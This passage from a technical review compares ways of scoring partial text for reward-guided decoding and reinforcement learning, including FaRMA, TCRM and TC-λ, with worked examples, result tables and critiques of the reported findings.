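A overtakes B at a $\beta$ of about 3.3. Below that, FaRMA's rule favours the wrong token. At $\beta = 1$, the exact policy scores 0.43 on the fine-tuning objective, which is average utility minus the penalty for drift. FaRMA's rule scores 0.38, barely above the 0.375 the reference model scores without steering.

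The first and last rows are the two limits, which *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) also describes, using $\beta$ for the reciprocal. For small $\beta$, the score is approximately

$$V_\beta(s) \approx \text{average reward} + \frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{variance of the reward}.$$

So the exact score is the average that controlled decoding uses plus a bonus for uncertainty, because steering can take advantage of a wide range of endings. A gets a much larger bonus than B because its endings differ more.

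How quickly the score approaches the reward of the best completion as $\beta$ grows depends on how rare that completion is. If the reference model generates it with probability $p$, the exact score can be as much as $\log(1/p)/\beta$ below its reward. For A1, which has probability 0.2, the gap is at most 0.32 at $\beta = 5$. For a completion with a one-in-a-million chance, it could be 9.2 at $\beta = 1.5$, the value at which FaRMA produced its highest-scoring summaries. Many other completions may be nearly as good, which would make the gap smaller. Still, for real text, the best completion's reward may be a poor approximation to the exact score at the values of $\beta$ people use.

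The scale of the rewards matters, as does $\beta$. In the counterexample with rewards of 6, −6 and 4, the exact score is higher for the risky prefix at any $\beta$ above about 0.34, so FaRMA's choice there is right even under fairly weak steering.

### Learning the exact score from samples

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* treats the exact policy's sum over continuations as intractable, so PARGS avoids that policy. But the sum is an average over the reference model's completions, so one can estimate it by sampling. Zhou and colleagues train a model to predict the distribution of final rewards from each prefix, then compute the exact score from that distribution for any $\beta$. The steered model writes the start of each training text and the reference model finishes it, so the training data include prefixes that steering produces.

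They tested this on mathematics, where an answer is either right (1) or wrong (0). If the reference model has a chance $p$ of getting from a prefix to a right answer, the exact score is

$$V_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 - p + p\, e^{\beta}\big).$$

This rises with $p$, so the exact score and the average always rank prefixes in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they steer. Suppose one token has a 90% chance of success and another 60%. At $\beta = 10$, the value in the main experiments, the exact score favours the better token by a factor of 1.5, while the average favours it by a factor of 20. If the chances are 10% and 1%, the factors are about 10 and 2.5. Using the average therefore steers strongly where the model would probably succeed anyway and too weakly where good tokens are rare.

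The results fit this reading. With a 1-billion-parameter model steering Llama 3 8B, the exact score raised accuracy on school mathematics from 69.1% to 78.4%, compared with 77.8% for controlled decoding. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model was 2.65 with the exact score and 6.39 with controlled decoding. Across two models and two sets of problems, accuracy was 0.6 to 2.2 points higher with the exact score than with controlled decoding, and the divergence was less than half as large. Part of this gain in accuracy may come from the training data, since a second round of data collection alone added about a point in a separate test.

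Rashid reports that FaRMA raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.4% to 68.9% on school mathematics and from 29.4% to 43.4% on competition problems, well ahead of DPO on both. These gains are surprising because best-completion scores should be nearly useless for such problems. Almost any partial solution, even one with a mistake, could still continue to a right answer and would therefore score 1. The most likely explanation is that the trained scores are not true maxima. The reward model learned from pairs of solutions, and limited training on the constraint probably left it giving lower scores to prefixes that resemble the rejected ones.

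## Scoring unfinished text by its expected final score

When steering is weak, the average final reward is a good prefix score, and controlled decoding trains a separate scorer to predict it. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta introduces temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), which instead trains a single reward model to score both finished and unfinished text. The model's output at the end of a response is the usual preference score, and its output at any earlier token should equal the average final score of responses that begin with the text up to that token.

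If each ending appears in the training data as often as the reference model would generate it, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.55 on the example tree, the same as in controlled decoding.

### Two extra loss terms

TCRM keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses and adds two penalties, which cover every prefix $s$ of both responses:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + 0.01 \sum_s \big[V(s) - r(y)\big]^2 + 0.1 \sum_s \big[V(s) - V(s')\big]^2.$$

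Here $V(s)$ is the model's output at the prefix, $V(s')$ is its output one token later, and $r(y)$ is its output at the end of the response. The lookahead term (weight 0.01) pulls each prefix score towards the response's final score, and the smoothness term (weight 0.1) pulls it towards the score one token later.

As in controlled decoding, the best fit under a squared error is an average. Suppose the data contain five responses that begin with A, one with a final score of 1 and four with a final score of 0. If A gets the score $v$, its lookahead penalties add up to $(1-v)^2 + 4v^2$, which is smallest at $v = 0.2$, the mean. (Penalising the absolute error would give the median, which is 0.)

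The smoothness term reaches the same result one token at a time. Like FaRMA's condition, it works back from the end, but each prefix's score is the average of the next scores, weighted by how often each token occurs, instead of the maximum. Repeating this step gives each prefix its average final score. If A and B are equally common, the prompt would score 0.375, halfway between 0.2 and 0.55.

The lookahead and smoothness terms match two standard ways of training a value model in reinforcement learning. The lookahead term works like Monte Carlo learning, which fits the value of a prefix to the reward that followed. This is noisy because one bad ending can lower the value assigned to a good opening. The smoothness term works like temporal-difference learning, which fits the value of a prefix to the estimate one step later. This is less noisy, but any error in the later estimate carries over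 to the earlier one.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) had already used the argument about averages for right-or-wrong labels, where the average is the chance that a partial solution reaches a right answer. In TCRM, the target is instead a preference score that the same model is still learning.

### Stopping the gradient

The same network produces the prefix scores and their targets, so training could also reduce a penalty by moving the target. The lookahead penalty would fall if the final scores moved towards the prefix scores, but this could bring the scores of good and bad responses closer together. Nikulkov therefore stops the gradient at the target, so each update treats the target as a fixed number.

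The stop also changes the solution for the smoothness term. Without it, each score settles halfway between the score before it and the average of the scores that can follow. On the example tree, with the final scores fixed and the prompt included, A would score 0.29 and B 0.46. B still scores higher than A, but the gap is half what it should be.

Nikulkov reports that final accuracy falls faster without the stop as the lookahead term gets more weight, but the published figures show it falling faster with the stop. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy on full responses was 88.3% with the stop and 90.8% without it. At a weight of 1, it was 72.8% with the stop and 83.8% without it. Swapped labels are an unlikely explanation, because prefix scores were also closer to final scores without the stop, as expected when both scores can move. At 0.01, the weight used in the main experiments, the stop made almost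 no difference.

### Targets further ahead

An earlier method, TC-λ, uses targets between these two extremes. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* to classify texts from their first few words, for example to predict whether a film review is positive. The target at each prefix is a weighted mix of the true label and the model's predictions at later prefixes. With $n$ tokens to go, the label has weight $\lambda^n$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is 60% with 10 tokens to go but 0.6% with 100 to go, so the targets for early prefixes come almost entirely from later predictions, on average about 20 tokens ahead.

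Maystre and colleagues show that learning from later predictions can require far less data than learning from final labels alone. In their example, a random process passes through layers of $W$ states each, and with enough data, learning from later predictions makes the expected squared error at the first layer $W$ times smaller. This happens because different sequences pass through the same states, so each sequence provides information about the others.

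Once two texts differ, they can never reach the same prefix again, because each prefix contains its whole history. If every prefix had its own separate score, averaging the final labels would give exactly the same number as averaging the scores of the next prefixes. Any benefit from using the next scores for text must therefore come from how a network generalises between similar prefixes. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly apply to language models.

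The method still worked well in practice. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way ranked a correct solution to a school maths problem above a wrong one almost 70% of the time after 8 tokens. Maystre and colleagues used it to start twice as many solutions as they needed and drop the lower-scoring half after 10 tokens. This took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than the standard methods they compared it with, for the same accuracy.

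In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used targets up to three steps ahead for mathematical reasoning. The scores changed more smoothly from step to step, and choosing among finished solutions improved by up to 6.6%. But the targets also include a reward for each step, so the scores are not simply expected final scores. Smoothness alone is not evidence of accuracy, since a constant score is perfectly smooth.

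### Accuracy halfway through a response

Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of the Skywork preference data and tested them on the rest. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, first at the midpoint of both responses and then at the end. The DPO scores are sums of DPO's implicit token rewards. TC-λ is adapted to use reward scores instead of class probabilities.

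| Base model | Ordinary reward model | DPO | TC-λ | TCRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 78.2 | 52.6 / 84.0 | 63.5 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 54.9 / 86.5 | 57.6 / 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 / 90.3 | 78.0 / 83.3 | 64.5 / 89.7 | 78.1 / 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 62.0 / 90.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 / 93.2 | 79.7 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 92.5 | 88.7 / 93.6 |
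| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | not tested | 88.9 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 / 92.6 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 71.7 / 92.3 | 84.7 / 92.5 |

Ordinary reward models were close to chance accuracy at the midpoint of the text, which fits the theorem that their training leaves prefix scores arbitrary. TCRM was much more accurate there on most models, and almost as accurate as ordinary reward models on the finished text. DPO's rewards were more accurate than TCRM's at the midpoint on three of the smaller models, but 6 to 11 points less accurate than ordinary reward models on the finished text.

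The effect of model size is less clear. TCRM's midpoint accuracy fell between 0.6B and 1.7B and again between 4B and 8B, then rose 14 points at 14B. Some of that rise may come from the training setup, since the two largest models also made a single pass over the data but used half the batch size, which gave them twice as many updates. TC-λ and the ordinary reward model also improved sharply at 14B. The paper doesn't report repeated runs.

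On the Llama model, with the weights from the main experiments, midpoint accuracy was 61.1% with the smoothness loss term alone, 77.9% with the lookahead term alone and 84.7% with both. TC-λ, whose targets are about 20 tokens ahead, reached 71.7%. A likely reason for this order is that a target one token ahead passes information back from the end very slowly, and responses can be hundreds of tokens long. A much larger smoothness weight of 3 raised midpoint accuracy to 82.1% but lowered final accuracy by about one percentage point.

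The Skywork data also seem unusually predictable from the first half of a response. In a separate test, with training and test data from the same source, TCRM's midpoint accuracy was 84.6% on Skywork, 76.1% on UltraFeedback and 66.1% on the HH dialogues. A model trained on Skywork scored only 58.0% on HH. Length may explain some of the accuracy, as in the truncation experiments of Qi and colleagues, because the longer of two responses also has the longer first half.

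### Changes in the score as token rewards

Subtracting each score from the next gives a reward for every token. In the example tree, the prompt's score is 0.375, so A gets −0.175 and B gets +0.175. The last token gets +0.8 in A1 and −0.2 in A2. These rewards are the sparse reward with shaping, using the expected final score as the potential.

If the scores are exact, these rewards average zero at every prefix, because the current score already accounts for the tokens that usually come next. A token that almost every writer would choose therefore gets almost no reward, even if it is necessary.

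Nikulkov tested this on a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while an ordinary reward model's scores were mostly noise. A drop indicates a lower expected final score, which can happen without an error. When the question was the capital of Italy and the answer was "It is Rome", the score dipped over the first two words and jumped at "Rome".

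### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical reasoning. It contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on solutions with and without errors.

For this test, Nikulkov trained TCRM on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. TCRM marks a step as wrong if the score falls too far between the end of the previous step and the end of that step.

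| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCRM, Llama 8B | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| DPO rewards, Llama 8B | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Trained on step labels, Qwen 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Trained on step labels, Qwen 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

TCRM's lead over DPO is small, and both are far behind the models trained on step labels. Size explains little of this gap, since the 7B model is almost as good as the 72B one. A Llama version of TCRM trained on the general Skywork preferences scored only 23.7, so high midpoint accuracy on preferences did not carry over to finding errors.

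A wrong step barely changes the expected score if the model usually recovers from it. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. A correct step can also lower the expected score if it starts an approach that the model usually fails to finish.

*SPRM* (2026) compares several kinds of training label on the same base model. Copying the final outcome to every step gave an average F1 of 29.5. Sampling completions to estimate each step's chance of success, which gives a better estimate of the expected outcome, raised this to 34.9. Labels that judged the steps themselves scored much higher, with 47.9 for human labels and 57.0 for labels from another language model.

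In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to predict each prefix's chance of ending in a right answer. It scored 45.6 on ProcessBench with Qwen3 8B and 39.1 with a 0.6B model, compared with 27.8 for DPO's rewards. Weighting early prefixes more heavily in training made the smaller model better at detecting errors, while weighting late prefixes more heavily made it better at choosing among finished answers. In reinforcement learning, adding the prefix scores to a check of the final answer raised the 8B model's average accuracy on mathematics from 33.5% to 36.3%.

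Labels for final answers can support much better error detection than this. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write out a check of each step before predicting whether the answer was right. The training rewarded only that prediction, yet it raised the model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 72B model's score. The starting score shows that the model already had much of the ability. Its step labels are judgments of correctness, not expected scores, so a developer can't directly use them to pick the unfinished draft most likely to succeed.

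### One model for reward and value

PPO normally needs a reward model to score finished responses and a value model to predict those scores from prefixes. TCRM can do both jobs. Nikulkov tested this with 8-billion-parameter Llama models and applied the penalty for drift separately, so that a prefix's value was just its expected final score.

| Setup | Peak memory per GPU | Time per training step |
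| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with a small trainable value adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| Frozen TCRM for both reward and value | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

The frozen version used 27% less memory and 19% less time, and the trained language model moved 26% less from its starting point. A separate reward model gave its responses scores comparable to those from ordinary PPO. The stronger test of quality used the adapter version, which saved memory but not time. On 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro chose the adapter version's responses 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's 34.3%. The remaining comparisons were ties or had inconsistent verdicts.

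These results give little evidence about whether the prefix scores are accurate. In these runs, each token's credit was the final score minus the value of the prefix before it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that even an arbitrary value function adds no bias when PPO subtracts it in this way, so bad prefix scores would only make training noisier. Using a frozen ordinary reward model to score the prefixes would have been a useful control.

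Prefix scores matter more in the common version of PPO that also uses later value estimates to calculate credit. Yuan and colleagues found that value models initialized from ordinary reward models scored early prefixes too low. Early tokens then got too much credit, and the language model learned to write shorter responses, which hurt its reasoning. Training the value model before PPO began was one of two changes that together raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 5.6% to 49.0%.

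A value estimate that only reduces noise may bring a small gain. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares 24 pairs of training runs on mathematics. Subtracting a learned value raised accuracy from 41.1% to 41.8%, while using changes in that value as token rewards gave 40.7%.

### Whose average it is

The target in TCRM is the reward model's own final score, because nobody observes the true quality of a response. If the model overrates long answers, it will also learn to overrate prefixes that tend to lead to long answers. Prefix scores can then predict the final score accurately even when that score is a poor measure of quality.

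Like PARGS's win rates, the average depends on who wrote the endings in the preference data. This matters during reinforcement learning because the model in training gradually changes how it finishes a text. Once the model completes A as A1 more than 55% of the time, A is the better start, but a frozen TCRM would still score it at 0.2. Gao and colleagues address this by updating their prefix scores on recent text from the model in training.

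The scores are only approximately the right averages, even for the training data. Nikulkov checked them in three ways, separately for preferred and rejected responses. Early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and this bias shrank towards the end. Exact averages would also produce this pattern, so it does not count against the method. For example, among responses that end up as A1, a score of 0.2 after A is always 0.8 too low. Prediction errors also shrank as the text grew, as they should, although the score often still jumped at the token that ends the response.

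The third check is more informative. If the prefix scores were exact averages, their errors should be unrelated to the scores. Instead, responses with high prefix scores tended to finish higher still, and those with low scores lower still, so the prefix scores were not extreme enough. Splitting the responses by which one won can also distort this relationship. A more direct test would take one opening, sample many endings from a known writer, and compare their average final score with TCRM's score for the opening.
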